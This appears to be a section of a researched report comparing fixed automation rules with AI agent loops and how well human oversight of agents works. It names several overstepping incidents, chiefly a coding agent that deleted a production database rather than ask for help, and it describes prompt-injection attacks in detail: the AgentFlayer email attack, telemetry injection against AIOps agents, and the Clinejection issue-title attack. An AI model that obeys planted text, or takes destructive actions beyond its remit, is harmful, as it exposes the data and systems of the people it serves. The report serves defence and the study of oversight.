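On 14 March 2025 an attacker moved the labels. Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, reported to a security mailing list that all 361 tagged versions of the component now led to the same malicious code. A job that had used the same old version for years received the new code even though the project had changed nothing. The code searched the build machine's memory for passwords and access keys and printed them in the job's log, which anyone can read if the project is public.

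The attacker had probably gained access through the same kind of rule. Unit 42's *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (2025), an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' security research group, traces the break-in to another component, reviewdog/action-setup, which the attacker had altered three days earlier. One of tj-actions' jobs ran that component indirectly and leaked a key with permission to change tj-actions' code. The attacker then made a change that looked like the work of a program that keeps dependencies up to date, and the project's settings merged it automatically. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, says only that the first compromise "potentially" enabled the second.

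The figure of 23,000 is the number of projects exposed to the attack. A project leaked a key only if its job ran while the labels pointed to the malicious code and the machine held a key, and strangers could read the logs only if they were public. The security firm Wiz, quoted in Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*, had at that point seen no keys sent to a server the attacker controlled. CISA nevertheless told affected organisations to treat every exposed key as stolen and replace it.

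A check outside the component led to the discovery. In *Harden-Runner detection*, Sharma (2025) describes how monitoring software from his company, StepSecurity, detected a job contacting an unexpected internet address. StepSecurity sells the software, but Unit 42 also credits the company with the discovery.

An engineer cannot tell the maximum loss per action from a rule of this kind alone, because it depends on what the build machine is allowed to do and what the stolen keys can open. Unit 42 found that the attacker first targeted Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, through one of its public projects. The job there could change anything in the project, and the attacker obtained a key with write access less than two hours before the wider attack. Unit 42 reports that he could not use Coinbase's secrets or publish packages. He might still have been able to add malicious code to the project,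 although its rule was only supposed to list changed files.

A company can recognise these rules by asking whether it could list every possible effect before seeing the message. It could for the bank-details rule, but not for a rule that automatically installs each new version of a program or runs a command copied from a support ticket. CrowdStrike's rule falls in between. CrowdStrike stresses that the file contained configuration data, not code, but the data still crashed the computers that loaded it.

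With some event triggers for agents, such as those in Copilot Studio, the event always starts the agent, but a language model then chooses what to do. The company can therefore no longer tell from the trigger which actions are possible.

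## What changes when an autonomous loop handles the signal?

Suppose the invoice company replaces its bank-details rule with an agent. The portal's message now goes to a language model that can look up suppliers, edit their records, make payments and send email. The model chooses each step after reading text that comes partly from the portal. A thief who controls the portal can therefore influence which actions the agent takes, as well as the values it uses. But the agent may also notice something odd that the rule would not have checked for.

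### How a signal moves through the loop

The harness first assembles the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. The context contains the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the portal's message. The model replies with a tool request, which names a tool and its arguments, such as a supplier and an account number. The harness runs the tool with the company's permissions, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its step limit.

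Let p be the standing instructions, s the signal, aₜ the model's request at step t and rₜ the result. With M for the model, each request is

aₜ = M(p, s, a₁, r₁, …, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

The signal s is part of the input at every step. The bank-details rule reads the portal's message once, but in a loop the message can affect the tenth action as directly as the first, unless the harness has removed or summarised it by then. M can also return different requests for the same input, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

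In the example, the thief might write no commands and only add a remark that the supplier closed its old account after a merger and that payments to that account will bounce. When the model looks up the supplier's record and finds a different account number, it already has an explanation for the difference, so it requests an update with the new number. Because the remark mentions bouncing payments, the model may also search for unpaid invoices and pay them early.

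The agent's own checks can mislead it further. If it asks the portal to confirm the change, its context will appear to contain two pieces of evidence for the false number.

Many agents also keep a memory, a set of notes that the harness adds to the context of later tasks. If an agent writes "supplier has moved to a new bank" in its memory, the thief's claim then looks like the company's own knowledge. The note stays wrong even after someone corrects the portal, and nothing in it shows where the claim came from unless the software attaches an integrity label.

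When a payment fails, conventional software repeats the same call or stops, but an agent can try another way, such as splitting a payment that exceeds a limit. This flexibility is useful when the failure is harmless, but the agent may also bypass a control that worked as intended. The error message is also a signal, so anyone who can write it can suggest the agent's next step.

The agent's permissions now determine how much harm the source can cause. With the fixed rule, the thief could only redirect the company's 200 daily payments, so the company could calculate its maximum loss. If the agent can create invoices, that maximum no longer applies, and if it can send email, the company may lose a customer list instead of money.

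### An email to a customer-service agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a simplified copy of the agent, which the security firm's researchers built and attacked. They did not attack McKinsey's own system, and they reported their results to Microsoft in February 2025.

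An email to the customer-service inbox started the copy of the agent. The agent looked in a file to find the employee responsible for the customer, fetched the customer's history from Salesforce, and forwarded the request and history to that employee. No employee took part until the forwarded email arrived.

The researchers emailed the agent's inbox as an outsider would. They asked for the names of its knowledge sources in one email and its tools in another, and the agent supplied both. They then used these names in another email to make the agent send the whole file of responsible employees. That file had only about ten rows, but the researchers estimate that the agent could have leaked about 100 at a time. Finally, they told the agent to fetch customer records from Salesforce and email them back. The reply contained dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in one message.

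A fixed trigger on the same inbox could have forwarded these emails to the wrong employee, but it could not have followed the instructions in them. The agent needed both the Salesforce lookup and the email tool for its ordinary work. The attacker learned from the agent which tools it had, and the attack used the two tools in an order the company never intended.

Zenity Labs does not say how many attempts failed, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. The inbox also accepted email from anybody, so the attack came from an untrusted sender rather than a compromised trusted source. Zenity Labs recommends restricting which addresses can start an agent. That would have stopped a stranger, but not an attacker using an approved customer's hijacked mailbox.

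Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it on 24 April 2025. The researchers' tests suggest that the fix was mainly a classifier that filters out text resembling an injection, and they expected other wordings to get past it. Seven months later, Capsule discovered ShareLeak in the same product, which supports the researchers' doubt that filtering would be enough.

### False error messages in IT operations

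Companies also use agents to diagnose and repair their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps. These agents read telemetry, which consists of the logs, measurements and request records that software produces about its own operation. Telemetry often contains text from outsiders, even though it seems trustworthy because the company's own software writes it. For example, when a visitor requests a page that does not exist, the server may copy the address into its error log.

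Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an attacker could use such quotations to control the repair. The attacker knew nothing about the agent and could use only the application's public interface.

The researchers automated the attack with a program that first listed the places where the application accepted input, then sent faulty requests with a chosen sentence in every field it could safely change. On a test social network, 120 requests left that sentence in 29 telemetry entries. One request asked to follow a user whose "name" was a false diagnosis that an outdated web server had caused the errors, with a recommendation to add a software repository and upgrade from it. The application found no such user and recorded the whole "name" in its log. In a real attack, the attacker would control the repository, so following the recommendation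 would let him install his own code.

The faulty requests also started the agent. The researchers had set an alert to go off when the system recorded more than 100 errors in 60 seconds, and the attack easily produced that many. So the attacker controlled when the investigation began and some of the evidence in it.

In the run that Pasquini and colleagues describe in detail, the agent spent its first four steps checking measurements such as network errors and memory use. At the fifth, it read the web server's log, which contained the planted sentence, and then recommended the attacker's upgrade. It also looked up the server's exact version and included it in its diagnosis. The attacker had not supplied that detail, and because it was true, it made the false explanation look better supported.

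The full experiment covered three test applications (the social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system), two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker sought one of three harmful repairs: adding the repository, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 runs in all. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed the repair the attacker wanted. Another model judged the runs, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

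The attack succeeded in 97% of runs on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system, an average of 90%. These differences came more from how the applications recorded requests than from the agents' caution. The hotel system's telemetry included only the URLs of requests, and URL encoding garbled the planted sentence. The shop produced more telemetry that the attacker could not alter, so the agent was less likely to read the attacker's text.

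The attack's success rate also varied by model, from 96% of runs with GPT-4o to 84% with GPT-4.1. The researchers think the newer model was more likely to detect that the planted entries looked broken and contained advice that didn't belong in a log. Attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded 82.2% of the time when it was combined with Flash, an agent design that supervises the workflow and draws on past failures.

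Success in this study meant a harmful proposal in a laboratory, not damage to a working business. Both models are also old by late 2026, so the 90% figure is not an estimate for current agents. The method is more likely to keep working, because error logs will still contain text from outsiders and an agent has to read the logs to find a fault.

### Does the agent notice?

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten ordinary prompt injections, which openly tell a model to abandon its task. They ran each one three times under the conditions that had been easiest for the attacker (the social network with GPT-4o and the simpler agent design). None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in 53.6% of the runs, ignored the text in 42.9%, and ran out of steps in 3.6%.

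This is good evidence that an agent can notice what a rule would miss. A rule that restarts a server after 100 errors would have restarted it every time without reporting the planted text. But the text the agent noticed looked like an attack. When the researchers presented a harmful repair as a plausible diagnosis, the agents usually accepted it. The diagnosis also consistently got past three injection detectors, including products from Microsoft and Meta.

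The changed account number is more like the diagnosis than the open command. The thief's remark about a merger would make the new number more convincing, just as the false cause made the false repair more convincing.

A company in effect tells its agent to rely on the portal, so it would be useful to know how much the apparent source of a text matters. The telemetry experiment doesn't separate the effect of the source from that of the content, because the planted text always appeared in the system's own logs. The study of agent skills by Wang and colleagues comes closer to separating them, because most of its attacks stopped working when the agents received the same text as an ordinary prompt instead of an installed skill. However, at least one of the agents had standing instructions to follow its skills, so the result doesn't show that the model itself would be more likely to follow text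 from a skill without those instructions.

A message from another agent could pose a similar problem. In some AIOps systems, one agent diagnoses the fault and a second carries out the repair. The second may receive a tidy report that includes the correct server version but omits the odd log entry behind the diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues argue that the added details make a false diagnosis more likely to pass review by a person or another model. This is plausible, but their 180 runs measured what the first agent proposed, not whether a second would question it. To test that, researchers would need to give the second agent the same proposal with and without the first agent's name on it.

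Noticing also protects less when the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 10% chance of success per attempt, 20 independent attempts give the attacker an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, since an agent that recognises a text once may recognise it again. If the agent only ignores a message it recognises, the attacker can try a new wording, but if it alerts someone who then disconnects the source, the attacker may get no further chance.

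### Removing outsiders' words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which does not depend on the model noticing an attack. Before the agent is deployed, the software sends the application requests containing a unique marker and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. For each type of entry containing the marker, the software creates a template that records these fields. When the agent later requests telemetry, the software replaces their contents with neutral labels such as "User#12". The agent can still see that a login failed and tell whether two errors involve the same user, but it cannot read what the user typed.

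The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded. They report that the missing text had a negligible effect on how well the agent diagnosed faults. They acknowledge that an incomplete set of templates would leave gaps, but argue that a company has an advantage in finding them because it can examine its own code.

The defence works because an engineer rarely needs a visitor's exact words to find a fault. An invoice agent, however, needs the exact account number the supplier typed. Replacing it with "Account#12" would stop the thief from redirecting payments, but it would also stop honest suppliers from updating their bank details.

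AIOpsShield also depends on the rest of the agent's input being trustworthy. The researchers say it cannot protect an agent against an attacker who poisons another source or installs a malicious tool. An attacker who compromised the monitoring system itself could falsify the error counts and times that AIOpsShield leaves untouched.

### When the agent can reach more than it needs

The "maximum completed effect" of an agent is hard to work out if its permissions are wider than they look. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, is an example. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an agent that read and answered new issues (problem reports that users file on GitHub). Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

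In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan describes the flaw. The workflow copied the title of each issue into the model's instructions. Khan wrote a title that posed as a tool error and told the agent to install a helper program before continuing. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.5, installed the program every time he tested it on a copy of the project, though he does not say how many tests he ran. The model was newer than those in the telemetry study, and it accepted a similar combination of a false error and a ready-made fix.

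The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could have used the agent to plant files in that cache, waited for the job to run them, and stolen the keys for publishing new versions.

Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026, and Cline removed the agent only after he published his findings on 9 February. Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), says that staff then deleted the wrong publishing token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another agent. The altered package stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying a blog post, reports about 4,000 downloads.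 OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Cline found no malicious code in the package.

It is less certain that the thief got the token through the issue agent. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache and calls the agent the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm that the thief used it. A separate investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the thief used the agent.

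An agent can also cause this kind of damage without an attacker. PocketOS makes software for car-rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* reports that a coding agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026 while working in its staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help.

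The agent could delete the database because it had found a token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, which hosted the database. The token gave access to everything in the customer's Railway account, and Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately, while the same action in Railway's dashboard could have been undone for 48 hours. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API.

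No account of the incident describes a false signal. The agent received an error and chose a destructive response. A fixed script would probably have failed at the same point and stopped. Abdelwahab writes that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. One incident can't establish such a tendency, and Railway has an interest in the explanation because its own token and delete function contributed to the loss. But the incident shows that checking the source would not have been enough. Even if the invoice company could guarantee that every message from its portal was true, it would still have to limit what the agent may do when something fails.

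### Triggers and loops compared

The customer-service copy, the AIOps agents and Cline's issue agent all combined the two designs. A fixed trigger started them, and a model then chose the actions. The PocketOS agent was already working on a task for a user. This difference affects how much control an attacker has, as the table shows.

| | Fixed trigger | Loop started by an employee | Loop started by a trigger |
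|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker chooses | When the rule fires, how often, and with which values | The content of a source the agent reads, which can influence its tools and arguments. The employee chooses the task and when it starts. | When the agent starts, how often, and what it reads, which can influence its tools and arguments |
| Worst case | The preset action with the most harmful values, as often as the rule can fire | Anything the agent's permissions and any credentials it finds allow, during tasks that employees start | The same range of actions, as often as the attacker can start the agent |
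| Repeatability | The same signal gives the same result if the system has not changed | Results vary, and the attacker has to wait for another suitable task | Results vary, but the attacker can send new signals until one works |
| Chance of noticing | Only what the author's checks cover | The model may notice, and so may the employee if they are watching | The model may notice, but often nobody is watching |
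| Ease of testing | Easy if the rule has few possible outcomes | Hard, because tests cover only a sample of possible runs | Hard for the same reason, and the tests must also include hostile starting signals |

The first column applies only to rules with a narrow preset action. If a rule runs whatever code the source sends, its worst case is closer to those of the loops, even though no model is involved.

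Neither kind of loop is easy to test, because the number of possible runs grows quickly with the number of steps. Five tools and six steps allow 5⁶ = 15,625 tool sequences, before counting different arguments, and the AIOps agents could take up to 35 steps. The model can also respond differently to the same input, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for a rule.

The company can still estimate how often its agent fails by testing it repeatedly. Suppose it sends the agent 100 different false account changes and the agent rejects them all. The true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20. At 200 invoices a day, a 3% failure rate would mean six bad payments a day if the thief tried to change every supplier's account. This estimate also assumes that the thief's messages resemble the test messages,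 and he has good reason to write different ones.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that splits the work into four logged stages. When a test fails, engineers can identify the stage that went wrong, correct it and rerun the work from there. This makes failures easier to explain but does not reduce the number of possible inputs.

### How real workflows mix the two

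Many systems fall between a fixed trigger and a free loop. A workflow may follow fixed steps and use a model only to sort incoming emails into categories. An attacker who writes one of those emails can influence its category, and so which branch the workflow takes, but cannot add a branch. Sorting an email into the wrong category therefore does no harm if every branch is harmless.

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied designs of this kind on n8n, a platform where users connect services by drawing a diagram. They collected 6,003 public workflows that use language models. Each is a file listing the workflow's steps and connections, so they could trace where a model's output goes. They followed it for up to six steps, looking for an outside action such as sending an email or changing a database.

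| How the model's output reaches an outside action | Share of the 6,003 workflows |
|---|---|
| Through workflow logic, such as a condition or a format check | 41.80% |
| Directly | 26.52% |
| Through a person | 2.78% |
| No path to an outside action found | 22.71% |
| The researchers could not trace the model's output | 6.20% |

In about 68% of the workflows, a model's output can reach an outside service without a person in between. The largest group, "workflow logic", may be less safe than it sounds. It includes any intermediate step that sorts, converts or checks the output, and a step that only converts a false account number into the right format doesn't correct it.

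The 2.78% figure is uncertain. Tang and colleagues placed a workflow in this group if any of its paths to an outside action included a person, so other paths in the same workflow might have no approval step. On the other hand, they looked for explicit signs of approval and may have missed some that the designers described differently. They checked 200 workflows by hand and report that their method traced the paths correctly.

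These are also public templates, many shared as examples or tutorials. Companies keep most production workflows private and may add approvals when they adapt a template. The files show which actions a design permits, but not how often anyone runs it or what the model does. The study therefore covers designs that people building such workflows can readily copy, few of which include approval gates.

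Error handling is more common than approval, but it mostly addresses failed steps rather than false values. Tang and colleagues found it in 1,829 workflows and could link it to a model's output in 684 of them. Typical settings make the workflow retry or continue after a step fails. A false value in the right format causes no failure, so it doesn't trigger these settings.

One template that the researchers examined in detail tracks invoice payments. An employee uploads an invoice to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Software converts the document to text, and a Claude model extracts details such as the vendor and the amount due. Ordinary code repairs the format of the model's answer, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. A fixed switch determines the next step. In ambiguous cases, the workflow messages a reviewer, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid,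 or archive it.

This design is more careful than most in the study, because the model never acts on its own and a person handles the doubtful cases. But Tang and colleagues point out that the checks look for malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous entries, and don't fully compare the extracted details with the original invoice. If the company handled changes of bank details in the same way, the thief's message would pass these checks and wouldn't be sent to the reviewer.

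## Do people notice when an agent has been misled?

In the n8n invoice template, a person sees only the cases that the workflow flags as ambiguous. The invoice company could instead send every change of bank details to a clerk, who would see the thief's account number and the agent's reasons for accepting it. This protects the company only if the clerk notices the problem. The experiments described here used job applications, program code and shopping websites instead of supplier portals, so they show how people behave in similar positions but don't measure how often a clerk would catch this fraud.

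### Working with an agent under attack

For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) built HAT-Lab, a platform where people do everyday and professional tasks with an AI agent that the researchers have secretly attacked. They recruited 303 participants through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. About half used AI every day, and 89% had at least a bachelor's degree.

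Each participant did three of the platform's nine scenarios in a session of about 40 minutes. In one, the participant plays a manager who asks the agent to pick the best job candidate, but a CV contains hidden text that biases the ranking. In another, the participant plans a trip, and a false description of one of the agent's tools makes it inflate a competitor's price. In the researchers' trials with OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attacks worked 98.9% of the time, so almost every participant would have worked with a misled agent.

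After the tasks, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. In the paper's headline results, the risk perception rate, which is the share who answered "Yes" or "Unsure", was 8.6%. The accurate identification rate, which is the share who also described the attack correctly in their own words, was 2.7%.

The abstract presents 8.6% as the share of all participants, but in the tables it applies only to the group that saw just a static warning at the start. The 2.7% seems to come from the same group. In a second group, which saw a small warning with every reply from the agent, 20.0% noticed something. In a third, which was interrupted by a dialog when the agent's output was suspicious, 25.0% did. Across all 303 participants, the rate was 14.1%. Another table counts 85 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, perhaps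 because it includes anyone who noticed something in at least one of their three tasks, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. The group sizes also differ between the text and the tables. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but even by the highest count, about seven in ten participants noticed nothing.

The interrupting dialog helped most when participants could easily check the output. With the dialog, the perception rate rose from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task, but only from 7.9% to 15% in the travel task. A warning about the changed bank account would probably be closer to the travel case, because looking harder at the number doesn't show whose account it is. The dialog also had an advantage that real software lacks, because the researchers had planted the attacks and knew which output was suspicious.

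Participants who had rated themselves as good at spotting problems with AI noticed attacks about as often as the others (8.0% versus 8.9%). Participants who trusted the agent less during the tasks noticed attacks more often, but this doesn't show that distrust helps, because noticing an attack would itself reduce trust.

The participants were doing a job with the agent and were never asked whether a proposed action should run, so the 8.6% doesn't measure how many would have rejected a harmful proposal. With an approval gate, the clerk at least knows she has a decision to make. Some attacks also left little to notice. In the email scenario, the agent leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. Because every scenario contained an attack, the study also doesn't measure how many people would have reported something odd about an agent that had not been attacked.

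### Checking work that looks correct

Some programming errors pass every automatic test, just as the thief's account number passes the company's format check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people find such errors in an agent's code. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent.

The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Its code was correct in two tasks. In two others, the code contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

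Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same for successes and failures, so a company can't expect to find its bad approvals by asking approvers how sure they were.

Time spent on the task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. But part of the difference may be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't prove that looking longer would have revealed the error.

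The researchers also traced where each check went wrong. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The table shows how many of the 71 tasks reached each stage.

| Stage | Tasks |
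|---|---|
| Silent defect with a usable result | 71 |
| The participant did more than run the compulsory tests | 65 |
| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| The participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop is between the second and third stages. Nearly everyone checked something, but many repeated an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. A clerk could make the same mistake with the bank account by confirming the supplier's name, the invoice total and the account number's format without calling the supplier.

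More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. By contrast, among HAT-Lab participants who saw only the static warning, 6.8% of technical professionals noticed something, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judged the quality of the output while trusting the process behind it. A gap of less than three points is weak evidence for a paradox, but their explanation would fit both results. A programmer can find a wrong calculation by reading the code, but programming skill can't reveal that the information behind a recommendation is false, just as bookkeeping skill can't reveal that a number in the books is a thief's.

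The defects in this study were mistakes the researchers inserted, not attacks. Participants' fix rate ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the average of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose. An attacker would prefer the kind that few people find. But people might check a real payment more carefully, since one participant said the tasks felt unimportant.

### Watching an agent use websites

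In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested an arrangement similar to after-the-fact review. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into a choice they might not want, such as a pre-ticked box that consents to data sharing. The researchers built 16 mock websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites.

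Participants watched a recording of the agent so that its behaviour would be the same for everyone. They could pause the video, approve the agent's actions by letting the video play, or reject them by skipping it.

The paper says that oversight reduced the risk in 14 of the 16 tasks. Its table of results shows a better avoidance rate in ten, the same rate in four and a worse one in two. That is still a benefit, but some of it may have come from the agent. Operator was the best of the six agents the researchers had tested earlier. Working without a supervisor, it avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. Those five give a better idea of what the person contributed:

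| Dark pattern | Avoided it alone | Avoided it while overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration presented as compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice changes a result by roughly nine percentage points. Oversight seems to have helped in most of these tasks, but people still accepted many manipulations they could have stopped.

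Participants often avoided harm without recognising it. They ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This habit is useful for an approver, because the clerk can hold the payment without identifying the fraud. But it works only when the agent's behaviour looks unusual, and recording new bank details after a message from the portal is part of the agent's normal job.

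Oversight also had drawbacks. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent and 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, and the agent may have given them less to notice by avoiding some of the manipulative patterns. But the interviews suggest that supervision also narrowed their attention. Several people looked only at the product the agent had selected or the browser tab it had opened. One accepted the agent's choice, then returned to the site and saw that the product might be the wrong size. Following the agent also left participants less attention for the website. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 said they had to guess why it had made a choice.

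### What does a high acceptance rate show?

These experiments put small groups in artificial situations. Software companies can observe many more people making real approval decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. The company doesn't explain the difference, so it doesn't necessarily mean that users have become less careful.

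Many users also stop answering prompts one at a time. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarises an Anthropic study from February 2026, fully automatic approval rises from about 20% among users with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40% among those with 750. The default setting requires approval of every action, and Anthropic warns that part of the rise may come from users changing it because they want Claude to work more independently as they learn what it can do, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Interruptions also increase with experience, from 5% to about 9%, according to the wiki. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes the same pattern. Experienced users appear to move from approving actions in advance to reviewing them afterwards.

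A 97% acceptance rate sounds careless, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because most proposals are harmless and a good reviewer should accept them. Let h be the share of proposals that are harmful, a the share of harmless proposals that the reviewer accepts, and u the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that she accepts. Her overall acceptance rate is

A = (1 − h)a + hu

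Suppose the invoice company's clerk reviews 200 payments a day and one of them would go to a thief, so h is 0.5%. Her acceptance rate is 99.5% if she catches the fraud and accepts every harmless payment, and 100% if she accepts everything without looking. The company loses $5,000 only in the second case, but the two rates are just half a percentage point apart. If she also sends back four or five honest invoices with queries, these outnumber the fraud, and her acceptance rate is almost no evidence of whether she would catch it.

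Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and treats the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They may, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone can reject a safe plan because they would rather build the feature another way.

Measuring the unsafe approval rate requires knowing which proposals are harmful, so Anthropic commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. The other 910 accepted it, for an unsafe approval rate of 86.4%.

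Of all the studies here, this one comes closest to the clerk's position, because the testers had to accept or reject a specific action. But they were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and each saw only one dangerous prompt. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automated reviewer, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The clerk's task may still be harder, because the commands in the study were meant to be obviously dangerous and a wrong account number doesn't look dangerous.

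### Why do people miss harmful actions?

Part of the explanation may be habituation, the weakening of a person's response to something that happens repeatedly. If every prompt looks the same and almost all are harmless, people come to press "accept" without reading. In Anthropic's test, people rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation but isn't conclusive, because the company doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, and testers who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

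Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People can defer to even the first recommendation they see. One HAT-Lab participant checked only the first few results and, once they matched, trusted the agent with the rest. An agent that gives reasons may strengthen this tendency. For example, a clerk who reads that a supplier changed banks after a merger has an explanation before she has thought to question the change. She could more easily doubt it if she first saw the old and new account numbers without the explanation.

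People also miss rare targets more often than common ones. Psychologists have found this in visual search tasks, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray image of a suitcase. When most images contain no target, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one. This can be a reasonable way to save effort, but it may also lead clerks to miss a larger share of frauds at companies where fraud is rare.

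The studies of agents don't separate these causes. In Anthropic's test, each harmless prompt made the testers more used to pressing "accept" and also gave them more reason to expect that the next prompt would be harmless. To tell the causes apart, researchers would have to independently vary the number of prompts, the share that are harmful and whether a recommendation is present, which none of the four experiments did.

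Dissanayake and colleagues offer weak evidence that expectations matter. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A single success may have made them relax. But the second group contained only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

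What might help depends on the cause. Asking for fewer approvals might reduce habituation, and having the clerk form her own view before she sees the agent's might reduce automation bias. Fraud would still be rare after either change, so she might still miss it for that reason.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Those three causes can affect even reviewers who have lost none of their skill. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewers' skill also declines as they oversee agents.

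They argue that an overseer needs to know the task, understand what the agent is currently doing, and be in the habit of questioning it. People keep these abilities through practice. When an agent takes over the work, people practise less and spend more time watching or approving. They then know less about the work and are less prepared to step in, even though the cases that still need them are the rare and difficult ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

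Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. A tired overseer is more likely to approve a plan that is confident and easy to skim, so training on approvals rewards such plans, which in turn encourage less scrutiny. They present this as a risk, not as an effect measured in agents.

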